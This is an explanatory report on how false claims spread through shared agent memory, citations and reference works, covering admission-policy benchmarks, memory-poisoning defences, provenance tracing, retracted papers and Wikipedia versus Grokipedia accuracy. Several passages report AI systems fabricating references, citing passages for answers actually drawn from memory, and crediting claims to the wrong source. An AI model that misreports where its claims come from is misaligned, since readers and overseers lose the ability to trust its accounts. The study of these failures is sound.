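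Telling a model to count each source once overcorrects for double counting, because the model then treats three partly independent reports as one. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on cases where reports under one source label had independent errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their estimates moved further from the correct probabilities. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases, and its estimates improved. The instruction suits exact copies, but it discards useful evidence when one supplier sends three separate test results.

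### A team, a store and a separate reader

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested what happens when a team of agents has to decide which claims to store. Their test is called the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, and its main part runs as follows:

1. Six agents work for six rounds. In each round, they receive any documents assigned to them and read the shared memory.
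2. They propose one-sentence claims, listing the documents and stored beliefs that each claim relies on.
3. An admission policy decides whether to store each claim, ask for more evidence, keep it private or abstain. Only stored claims become visible to the other agents.
4. The store logs everything that agents write or retrieve.
5. After the last round, a separate reader that sees only the store answers a question in at most ten words.

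The researchers fixed in advance each document's *lineage*, the chain of copying that links it to its first source. In one scenario, two agents receive web pages that name different people as the new head of an invented county board, and two rounds later another agent receives an official record that confirms one of the names. Other scenarios use copies of a single document, independent confirmations, or facts that build on earlier ones.

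Li and colleagues ran 100 configurations with each of four model families: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In each run, the same model served as the agents, the reader and, where the policy used one, the judge. The table gives the range across the four families. It reports false answers as a share of all configurations, and correct answers as a share of those that had a true answer.

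| Policy | Rule | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private only | Store nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Share all | Store everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | Store a claim if a cited document supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Independence vote | Merge documents with nearly identical text, then require two that support the claim | 11–18% | 17% |
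| DEPEN | Discount documents from suspected copiers, following Dong and colleagues | 11–18% | 15–17% |
| Review all correlated | Send a claim to review if its supporting documents seem connected | 11–18% | 13–17% |
| Governance | Store a recent claim from an authoritative type of source if nothing contradicts it | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Model judge | Let a language model decide after reading the claim, its documents and the stored beliefs | 19–45% | 40–78% |

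The researchers invented all the facts, so they knew exactly what was true and who had copied whom. The results therefore show how the policies behave in these scenarios, not how often such failures occur in real companies. Many of the detailed comparisons also use only ten configurations per model family.

Among the model judges, Qwen admitted every claim, true or false, and Gemma admitted nearly every one. Claude rejected about half of the false claims but also more than half of the true ones.

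### How readers treat a false belief

In 553 tests, the store held one false belief about the question and no true one. The reader repeated the false belief in 97–99% of these tests, depending on the model family. Its instructions described the beliefs as vetted and ruled out other sources, and no model could have prior information about an invented county board. The result is weak evidence that models accept false claims too readily, but it shows that when a reader has no other source, the admission policy is the last chance to stop a false claim.

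When the store also held a true belief, the reader gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and gave both answers in another 29%. Claude gave the false answer, alone or with the true one, in 16% of its tests, and Qwen did so in 60%. The true belief helped less when the store held three or more false ones, and 42% of the 24 answers in those tests were false.

All of these tests used scenarios in which an official record later confirms the true claim, so Li and colleagues limit the finding to such scenarios. A true belief might help less if it came from another web page, since the reader would have no official confirmation.

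### Rejecting copies also rejects true claims

The three policies that look for copies (the independence vote, DEPEN, and review all correlated) stored 12–33% of the false claims they received but only 5–13% of the true ones. They stored nothing in the 60 basic configurations for each family. Every true claim they stored came from the ten configurations in which one agent received two independent documents at once.

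This is probably partly because the policies consider only the documents cited in a proposal. If the support agent finds one document and the purchasing agent finds another, each proposal has a single source, and neither is accepted. The benchmark therefore shows that these policies can reject copies, but not that they recognize genuine confirmation spread across a team. Requiring two sources for everything is also too blunt, since one source at 80% may be enough for a chair's color but not for its weight limit.

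The policies often failed at their main task as well. They rejected every false claim backed by a word-for-word copy, but when somebody reworded the copy, 65–72% of readers gave the false answer. DEPEN did no better because this version used the same text comparison as the independence vote. This isn't a fair test of the original DEPEN method, which needs far more shared questions than one small team provides. Grouping documents by meaning worked much better, using a model to check whether each text implies the other. In tests with Qwen and Claude, only 10% of the false claims with a reworded copy entered the store.

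Another approach is to store more claims and scrutinize them later. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) proposes discounting connected memories when an agent retrieves them, so that a true claim with only one source stays available. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) presents a rule that holds claims for review as a serious alternative to its own, more cautious policy. That rule depends on someone doing the reviews, because a claim doesn't reach the reader until it has been reviewed.

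Li and colleagues also tested policies on 400 fixed cases, assembled largely from public data, in which the prescribed decision was to require two independent sources. Two simple programs trained on similar cases made the prescribed decision about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best fixed rule and 41–48% for the model judges. The evidence apparently contains useful signals that the fixed rules ignore. But this part of the benchmark measures agreement with a two-source rule, so a program could score well without being able to identify true claims.

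### A gate that depends on labels

The governance policy had the best balance of false and correct answers because it stored claims only from documents labelled authoritative, such as official registers. It worked well in scenarios that included such a document and gave no correct answers in the others.

It also relied entirely on the label. Copies labelled as web text, reworded or not, never got a false claim into the store. When a reworded copy was labelled as a register document, readers gave the false answer in 70% of configurations.

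The 70% and the 6–9% in the table describe the same errors. Across the four families, 40 configurations (ten per family) contained a mislabelled copy, and the readers gave the false answer in 28 of them. They gave no false answers under this policy in the other 360. The overall rate is therefore low because the benchmark rarely mislabels a document. If half of all configurations had contained such a copy, the rate would have been about 35%.

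A retailer that uses such a gate should therefore have software assign the labels, based on verified signatures or its supplier list, rather than let agents enter them. This would stop someone from passing off a blog post as a safety register.

### When the policy knows exactly who copied

Li and colleagues tested whether better copy detection would solve the problem by giving the independence vote the true lineage of every document, which no real policy would have. The vote then rejected every copy, reworded or not. But when two independent documents supported a claim, the vote stored it in 19 of 20 configurations if the claim was false and 18 of 20 if it was true, a difference too small to be meaningful.

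Sources that obtained their information independently can still be wrong. Two testers who have never spoken can each load an Alder chair, fail to notice a crack, and report that it holds 150 kg. Checking whether one copied the other would not reveal the mistake.

Independent confirmation can still be useful despite this result. The researchers created as many false independent pairs as true ones, so in these configurations agreement could not help a policy tell them apart. Outside the benchmark, independent sources should agree on a true claim more often than on a false one. If each source is four times as likely to state a true claim as a false one, and the starting odds are again even, two sources that agree are wrong in only one case out of 17. The 95% is the share of false claims accepted after two independent sources have made the same mistake. To estimate how often sources make the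 same mistake, which the benchmark doesn't measure, a company needs to know how often its own sources have been right before. To catch the remaining errors, it needs a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory certificate for the chair.

### Mem0 and A-MemGuard in the same test

Li and colleagues also put parts of two published systems into the benchmark. The first was Mem0, the memory product that had rewritten planted remarks as facts in Kwon's tests, which they used as the shared store with every claim admitted. Mem0 merged many repeated claims, including 86% of those admitted in the Llama runs, but it mostly merged new false statements into ones already in the store. Readers gave false answers in 32–51% of configurations, about as often as with the ordinary store. Removing duplicates saves space and stops later software from counting them as extra votes, but it leaves the original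 falsehood in place.

A-MemGuard, a defense against poisoned memories, checks a claim for consistency with the documents it cites and the five most similar stored beliefs. It rejected none of the false claims in the Qwen and Claude runs, 1% in the Gemma runs and 18% in the Llama runs. It also withheld about a third of the true claims in the Claude runs. Each false claim came with a document that supported it, so there was no inconsistency to find.

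A consistency check can even make a memory store less accurate. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that adds notes to a store and later reads them. A check that favored consistent notes pushed the false share of the store to 99.3%, because most notes were false and the check favored the majority. Labeling notes by source changed the outcome only when the labels correlated with whether the notes were true.

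### How much harm the copying itself does

When agents read one another's claims, they repeat many of them. Li and colleagues measured this by storing every claim but preventing the agents from reading the store. Claude's agents then proposed 2.2 claims per configuration, down from 8.3, so about three-quarters of their proposals had come from reading the store. But the number of false claims entering the store barely changed, from 28 to 27 across 60 configurations. The falsehoods came from the documents, and the agents' repetition mainly added apparent agreement. That agreement could do more damage under a policy that counts supporters, but the experiment didn't test such a policy.

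Asking agents to declare what they copied isn't a reliable way to trace where a claim came from. Qwen's agents declared no reliance on stored beliefs for any of their 78 claims in the basic configurations, even though they were instructed to declare it. The store's log can serve as a cautious substitute. If an agent had already retrieved a belief when it proposed the same claim, the software could treat the proposal as a copy unless it cites a new source. In the retailer's case, the support and catalog agents would then add no evidence for the 150 kg limit, because everything they wrote goes back to the same brochure.

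Recording these links would also make errors easier to correct. The benchmark's store let agents dispute, demote or replace beliefs, but none of the tested policies used these options, so all 1,695 false beliefs that entered the store stayed there.

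## Tracing an answer back to its evidence

With a record of what each agent had read, the retailer could trace the 150 kg weight limit back to a single brochure. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a similar service, called *provenance tracing*, for any claim someone reads. A reader who hovers over a sentence in a news article, a research paper or an AI answer would see where the claim came from and how well supported it is. The research group published the idea as a design for others to build.

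### How the tracing would work

Suppose a news article gives the Alder's weight limit as 150 kg. In Forethought's design, the software would do roughly the following:

1. It splits the article into single claims and labels each one as new or taken from elsewhere, and as fact or opinion.
2. It follows the citations for each claim back to their sources, and then follows the citations in those sources. Where a citation is missing, it estimates where the claim probably came from.
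3. It calculates a reliability score from the quality of the sources at each level, taking account of circular citations and conflicts of interest.
4. It stores its assessments of frequently cited sources in a public database, where people can endorse individual links or object to them.

The reader would see a tree of sources or a one-screen summary. AI answers are easy to include if the system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because the software can record which passages it retrieved. Forethought suggests giving little trust to AI answers without sources, which would encourage developers to supply sources.

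The scores depend on how often each source has been right. A companion design, *reliability tracking*, would collect the public statements of a person or organization and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then compare them with primary sources and later events. The results could supply the error rates that Bondar's certificates for tool data leave out.

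Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on the depth of the analysis. The number of claims also limits how precisely a record can measure accuracy. If 90 of 100 checked claims are right, the source's true accuracy is probably between 83% and 94%. If only ten of those claims concern furniture safety and nine are right, the range for that topic is 60% to 98%.

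Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in behavior, because people have less reason to mislead others when doing so damages their record. If most public statements were honest, it would be harder to gain power through manipulation and easier to notice which actions risk catastrophe. Early users might include developers of RAG systems that need very reliable claims, and scientists who want to know which results are robust.

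Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier, but several obstacles remain. Language models would do much of the work, and their errors would accumulate along a chain of sources. A model that reads each link correctly 95% of the time gets a chain of five links entirely right only 77% of the time. Covering everything would be expensive. The system is also complex and most useful at a large scale, so its first builders would get little feedback on their design choices. While the origin of a claim is mostly a matter of fact, its credibility is partly a matter of judgment. People with poor ratings might attack the rating service or sue it.

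Getting people to use such tools is another problem. Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) asked forum readers to point out problems with the designs in *Some tools for collective epistemics*. One replied that browser extensions are almost never widely adopted, but then found that about 30% of internet users have an ad blocker. Another suggested building the tools into AI assistants. That seems more promising for retrieved context, because software can check every source it uses without relying on people to hover over every sentence, which few will do.

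### Retrieved, cited and influential documents

Tracing an AI answer starts with identifying the documents it came from. Logs like ContextNest's list the documents the agent received, and the answer lists the documents it cites. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) distinguishes both sets from the documents that influenced the answer.

A small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters answered 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from different documents. The system retrieved ten documents per question and could cite at most two. It got 53.5% of the questions right, while its citations scored 71.6% against the documents that the benchmark lists as the right evidence. It therefore often cited the right documents but gave an answer that was scored as wrong.

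To measure a document's influence, Faizan and Alharthi removed it, generated the answer again, and calculated

*φ* = 0.8 Δ*a* + 0.2 Δ*c*

Here Δ*a* is the share of words that appear in only one of the two answers, and Δ*c* is the same measure for the citations. A score of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the two versions have nothing in common. Because this scoring takes eleven runs per question, they left it out of the full test and reported it for a single example.

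The model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two right documents. But according to the influence score, one of those two had only a weak effect, while seven of the eight uncited documents shifted the answer or its citations. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that documents about other American filmmakers helped stabilize the answer.

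The scores make this hard to accept. "Weak" means below the median for this question, and the average score was 0.97. Since no score can exceed 1, even the lowest of the ten documents must score about 0.7, so removing the "weak" source also changed most of the output. The average also implies that the new answers shared less than 5% of their words with the original, which is strange for a yes-or-no question. The model may have changed its wording or format whenever the prompt changed. Reordering the same ten documents would show how much of the score is unrelated to evidence.

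Removing documents one at a time can also miss real influence. If two documents both give Wood's nationality, the model can still find it in one when the other is removed, so both may score zero. Removal can also miss a document that raises the model's confidence in an answer from 60% to 90% without changing the answer. The example shows that perfect citations don't identify which documents the output is sensitive to, but one question isn't enough to tell how often the cited documents differ from those.

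### Did the model already know the answer?

A model may also cite a passage for something it already knew from training, as the support agent might have done with the refund limit. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often this happens by replacing a date or other number throughout the passages with a false one and asking again. A model repeated 1967 when the passages gave that as the year of the first iPhone, so it had used them. But it still answered 1037 when the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, and it cited two of those passages, so the date came from memory.

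Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. The rate was highest for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Within the Qwen family, it rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation. Claims from the passages were cited about as often, so a reader couldn't use citations to tell the two kinds of claims apart.

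The rate depends on how implausible the false number is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so the smaller change gives a fairer estimate. The first version of the test also left the true date visible to the model in passage titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When the researchers corrected this, the same model's rate in the standard test fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

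An operator would prefer to detect claims from memory without editing passages and generating a new answer. The model's confidence when it writes a claim doesn't help with this. Suppose that without any passages, a model assigns a probability of 90% to 1037 as the founding year of the Seljuk Empire, and 2% to the correct founding year of an obscure village. Once the prompt contains passages with both dates, both probabilities rise to 98%, so the claims look the same. They differ in the probabilities the model assigned without the passages, and in how much the passages changed them.

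Abbas and colleagues scored each signal by how often it ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages, so guessing would score 50%. With the passages present, the model's probability for the disputed number scored 46% to 58% on the five larger models, and none of these scores differed reliably from guessing. Comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the passages averaged 79% across all six models. Removing passages one at a time, much as ProvenAI does, scored only 54% to 67%.

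Even the best signal mainly measures whether the model could have produced a claim from memory, rather than whether it did. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen could produce the original number without passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. When the researchers used the signal to flag suspicious claims, at most 45% of the flags were correct. Flagging is still worthwhile if missing a claim that came from memory is much worse than making a reader check a sound citation.

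Automatic checks of whether the passages support the claim did no better than guessing. The researchers had removed the true date from every passage, and the checking model failed to notice the mismatch. A program that compared the numbers would have caught it. Abbas and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That is plausible in ordinary use, where the passage contains the date, but not in this test.

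Comparing numbers would also catch some of the most harmful cases outside the laboratory. Suppose an airline lowers its baggage limit, and a model repeats the old limit from training while citing the updated page. Software can block the answer because the two numbers don't match. If the numbers match, the citation at least leads the reader to real support. Even then, the operator can't assume that correcting the page will correct the model's next answer.

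### Crediting the right tool

An agent with several tools may attribute a true claim to the wrong one. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a patient's chart for the finding that the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths. The finding comes from a clinical trial, while the chart contains only the patient's own data. A checker that pools all the tools' results would accept the claim because one result supports it.

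ProvenanceGuard, developed at Multiverse Computing, keeps tool results separate. For each claim, it finds the tool result with the most similar vector and checks whether that result supports the claim. It then compares the result's source with the one the answer names or implies. If any claim fails, it blocks the whole answer.

The researchers prepared 50 answers with one swap each, crediting a fact from a patient's record to the medical literature or vice versa. ProvenanceGuard caught all 50. If it caught only 93% of such swaps in general, it would catch all 50 less than 3% of the time (0.93⁵⁰), so the result is good evidence that it catches most swaps of this kind. But the swaps were obvious, and the two kinds of source are easy to tell apart. Because all 50 answers contained an error, a program that flagged every answer would have scored just as well.

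Among 361 claims from recorded sessions, ProvenanceGuard blocked 205, 138 of them correctly, and missed one that it should have blocked. It identified the right source for 85.8% of the claims that had one, but it never had more than two sources to choose from. In a harder test with many similar sources, it identified the right one 50.3% of the time. This fell to 39.2% for claims where the candidates included a different patient's chart or another wrong chart on the same topic.

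The recorded sessions didn't mix patient records with literature, so they can't show how often agents make such mistakes on their own. A hospital that installed the tool would learn in the first weeks how many correct answers it blocks. People would still need to check a sample of the accepted answers to find out how many credit the wrong source.

### When a cited answer becomes a source

A wrong citation does more damage when other systems use the answer as a source. Suppose the support agent credits the Alder's 150 kg limit to the safety regulator, although the number came from the brochure. A shared memory that admits claims from official sources might store it. The catalog agent then publishes the limit on the product page with the same credit, and another company's shopping assistant finds the page. The assistant cites the page correctly, and someone who checks only that citation will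 find nothing wrong. To find the mistake, the trace has to go back to the regulator's own document. (In encyclopedias, such a chain can even become a circle, when an article cites a source that copied it.)

Bad citations can build up in large numbers, as they have in scientific publishing. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 林 (2026) interviewed Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led a screening of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, and journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. These figures are approximate because the screening system was 91% accurate. Topaz began the study after a journal editor spotted an invented reference that a chatbot had added to a commentary, which Topaz had missed despite checking it carefully.

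Some of these errors come from using a language model for a task that ordinary software can do. ifeng's *谁的锅？* (2026) describes a commentary that the journal PNAS retracted in July 2026, nine months after publication. Its authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn ID numbers from PubMed, a database of medical papers, into formatted references. Most of the references couldn't be found in public databases. A database lookup would have returned the correct entries. An AI system that passes citations to another should therefore pass on the ID numbers and let software fill in the rest.

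*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that distortions will compound as AI systems write papers that later systems read. Chauhan estimates that a single pass through search, writing and automated review can amplify the literature's bias toward positive results by a factor of 2.18. That number is the product of three assumed factors (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2), informed by earlier studies. It illustrates how small biases multiply, but nobody measured it in a working system.

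### Papers that journals have withdrawn

A citation can be accurate even though the journal has retracted the paper. The paper still exists, its text is unaltered, and the cited passage supports the claim.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers, ten among the most cited and five recently retracted. For each paper, they asked each tool to give an overview of the paper's topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, say whether its journal had retracted it, and explain why. The table shows, for each tool, the number of papers for which it got all five answers right and the number it included in its overview or list of articles without a warning.

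| Tool | All five answers right | Included without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools, which are made for researchers, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several such tools rely on databases that their operators don't regularly update. The test covered only 15 papers, so small differences between tools mean little. The scoring was strict, because an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. But a tool could avoid an error in the third column by failing to find the paper.

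The same ambiguity affects *AI misuse of retracted literature*, which covers 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek only one. DeepSeek may have been better at avoiding retracted papers, or just worse at finding the paper behind each question.

Labenbacher and colleagues ran their tests between June and September 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the problem persists. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) described in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017.

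Models can't reliably recall retractions from training. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. The models denied the retraction in 82% to 88% of cases.

Following references backward won't reveal a retraction either, because a retraction notice is published after the paper it retracts. Tracing an answer therefore also requires searching for newer documents about each source, and the collection that contains the source may not have them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train models, contains about 12,229 retracted papers. For 79% of the retracted papers in a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

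A separate catalog works much better. In the same study, the research index OpenAlex flagged 392 of 400 randomly chosen retracted papers, or 98%. An AI tool could look up every paper in OpenAlex before citing it. But the sample included only papers retracted at least two years earlier, so the index may miss a larger share of recent retractions.

The tool should also give the reason for the retraction. Of the papers the researchers matched to the collection, 27% were retracted for errors or unreliable results, 11% for plagiarism and 10% for duplicate publication, according to the notices. A plagiarized finding may still be true, so the trace should lead to the original paper.

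Under Forethought's design, a retraction might also lower the scores of papers that cite the retracted one. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) examined about 10.5 million biomedical papers. Journals later retracted 0.035% of those that cited no retracted work, 0.27% of those that cited one retracted paper, and 0.83% of those that cited three or four. Citing retracted work is therefore only a weak warning sign. Of the 4,323 papers later retracted, 84% had cited no retracted work. Of the papers that had cited some, 99.7% were not retracted during the study. Some of the unretracted papers may be flawed too, but many papers cite a retracted result only as background or to criticize it. A better rule would lower a paper's score only if its conclusion depends on the retracted result, much as Tether reopens only the items that depend on something that has failed.

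## Wikipedia and Grokipedia: measuring the accuracy of a shared reference

Tracing each claim to its source takes time, so people and AI systems often rely on a reference work that others have already checked. The most widely shared one is Wikipedia, which volunteers write and edit. Developers train language models on its articles, retrieval systems search them, and researchers use them as the answer key when they test a model's accuracy. The same error can therefore appear in a model's training data, in the passage it retrieves, and in the test meant to catch it.

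In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia that it generates with its language model Grok. Both encyclopedias are too large for anyone to check every statement, so a developer who wants to build on either has to estimate how often it is wrong.

### What Wikipedia's edit history records

Wikipedia keeps every saved version of an article. A public page lists the time of each version, the account that saved it and usually a short comment, and readers can compare any two versions word by word. An auditor who knows when an agent read an article can look up the text as it stood then. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, also publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia. Many outsiders keep old copies, which would expose a secret rewrite of the version history.

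Volunteers use these records to catch bad edits. *Adding evidence of the effects of treatments into relevant Wikipedia pages* describes watchlists that notify editors when a page changes, a list of recent changes for review, and restrictions on who may edit controversial pages. Many editors watch famous pages, but an obscure page may have no watchers.

The edit history doesn't record who read a sentence and found it correct. If a sentence has stood for six years, hundreds of editors may have checked it, or none. An account name doesn't show whether its owner works for the company the article is about. A footnote names a source, but readers have to open the source to learn whether it supports the sentence.

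### A joke that acquired a source

Wikipedia's rules require a published, reliable source for the information in its articles. An unsourced claim can appear to meet this rule through *circular citation*, in which a newspaper copies the claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the newspaper as the source.

In July 2008, an American student named Dylan Breves edited the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. He added that people also call it the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up as a private joke. British newspapers began to use the name, and so did a book from a university press. By 2014, the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 piece in the *Telegraph* as evidence for it. The claim now had a proper footnote to a national newspaper, but all the evidence still went back to Breves. (Names are a strange case, because if enough people use an invented one, it becomes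 correct.)

The edit history can expose such a loop, since it shows that the name entered the article two years before the cited piece appeared. Software could flag every claim that is older than its source. Many flags would be false alarms, because editors also add good sources to sentences written years earlier. A person would have to check whether the newer source had evidence of its own.

### Nature's comparison with Britannica

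In the best-known early measurement, the journal *Nature* compared Wikipedia with *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in December 2005. It sent experts pairs of science articles without telling them which encyclopedia each came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also counted 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article.

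Britannica demanded a retraction. It objected that *Nature* had sent reviewers excerpts, text combined from several articles, and material from Britannica's yearbook and student edition, and that nobody had verified the alleged errors. *Nature* refused, arguing that mistakes by reviewers who didn't know the source should affect both sides equally. This answers the complaint about unverified errors but not the one about excerpts, because a shortened article can appear to omit something the full one contains. The comparison also covered only science, and both encyclopedias have changed a great deal since.

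### Searching Wikipedia for contradictions

Language models have made larger checks practical. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) searched the English Wikipedia for facts that contradict others in it. For example, one article dates the creation of a French nobleman's title to 1515, but a table in another article dates it to 1492, the year he was born.

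The researchers drew 700 random facts from a copy of Wikipedia dated November 1, 2024. Their program, CLAIRE, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting passages and flagged 44 of the facts. People then reviewed the flags and confirmed 23 contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample. With 99% confidence, the rate for the whole encyclopedia is between 1.6% and 5.0%, which would mean 38 to 122 million contradictory facts. The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

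The true share of false facts could be lower than this figure, however, because when two statements contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the one in the sample may be correct. The share could also be higher, because the method misses false statements that no other article contradicts. The Brazilian aardvark might well have passed. Since the method measures how well Wikipedia agrees with itself, it is a good way to find pages that need attention but not to estimate accuracy.

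Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 confirmed contradictions. More than half involved numbers, and 23% involved numbers that differed by exactly one, often in a year. Such a small difference seldom matters to a reader of history, but it matters on a test that accepts only one answer. In AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have unique answers, 4.0% of the answers contradicted something else in the same copy of Wikipedia. A model can therefore be marked wrong for repeating a claim from a Wikipedia article.

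People still need to review the program's work. In a test on the collection, the program gave a contradictory fact a higher suspicion score than a consistent one only about 75% of the time, and it often mistook one person or place for another with the same name. But eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than without it.

### Where Grokipedia gets its facts

Musk has long accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias and, according to Fortune (2025), called it an extension of "mainstream media propaganda". The day after Grokipedia launched, he predicted that it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy", as Tuquero (2025) reports in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*.

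Much of Grokipedia began as a copy of Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 articles, nearly the whole site, within three days of its launch. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for an arm of Wikimedia but did the study independently.) Of these articles, 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were also copied. One, on an Indian power station, reproduced Wikipedia's text, including the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". An agent that finds a claim in both encyclopedias may therefore have only one source for it.

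To compare the sources that the two encyclopedias cite, Triedman and Mantzarlis used a list on which Wikipedia's editors rate 880 websites:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

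Most citations go to sites that aren't on the list. Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources, but that alone would raise the last figure only to about 1.2%. A fairer objection is that Wikipedia's editors wrote the list and try to follow it. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with outside ratings and got a similar result. Highly rated sites received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

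*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) sorted citations by type and found proportionally fewer academic and news sources in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. The difference appeared in 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles and again in 200 pairs on core topics, which the researchers collected in September 2026. The later set suggests that the shortfall has persisted since Grokipedia's launch. Domain counts seem to conflict with this finding, since academic sites take up 19 places among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. But those 100 domains supply just a quarter of Grokipedia's citations.

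A weak source can still be right, so none of these figures is an error rate, but they do show which claims deserve a closer look. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta recalls that Grokipedia's original entry about her claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election. She says this is false. The claim had a source, but she considers that person a crank.

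### How many of Grokipedia's claims are false

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, come closest to an error rate. They took 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles that also exist on Grokipedia and had a language model extract up to ten factual claims from each Grokipedia version. The same model then compared the claims with Wikipedia and, separately, with a selection of other reputable websites:

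| Verdict on Grokipedia's claims | Against Wikipedia | Against other websites |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 79.1% | 73.4% |
| False | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable | 19.1% | 24.9% |

The 1.8% error rate depends on the verdicts of a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. A person who reviewed 99 of those verdicts, 33 of each kind, considered only 24 of the claims false, so at least nine of the 33 "false" verdicts were mistaken. Marking false claims as supported would matter more. If one of the 33 claims marked as supported were really false, and the same share held throughout, the error rate would rise by about 2.4 percentage points, more than doubling. A sample of 33 is too small to rule this out. Saeed and Razniewski also had an interest in the result, since they ran the comparison to show that their own machine-written encyclopedia did better.

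The unverifiable claims are a bigger problem, because some of them are false. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), a journalism teacher who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's article about himself. He found 32 errors in 5,600 words, including an award from Manhattan College that he never won. A judge that searches the web for evidence would probably call the award unverifiable, since nobody publishes lists of the awards a person didn't win. If the judge's other verdicts were right, the share of false claims could be from 1.8% to 20.9%.

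Grokipedia's article on Adair has about one error every 175 words. If each 20-word sentence makes two claims, nearly 6% of its claims are wrong. This rate can't replace the average from the larger study, because it comes from a single article whose reviewer could spot errors that no outsider would notice. But articles about moderately well-known people may well be less accurate than the heavily edited ones in that study. A second Grokipedia article merges Adair with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Both articles carry the label "fact-checked by Grok". Adair found no errors in his Wikipedia article, which is only 700 words long, although he thinks it gives too much space to trivia and leaves out criticism. He also credits Grokipedia with finding details in obscure parts of the web that Wikipedia lacks.

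### An edit log that changed afterward

Readers can't edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest changes, which Grok approves or rejects. A public log lists the decisions. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found no decisions after late April. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24, and none of the main text had changed. Weeks after SpaceX went public on June 12, Grokipedia's article on the company still didn't mention it. According to Adair, updates resumed in late September.

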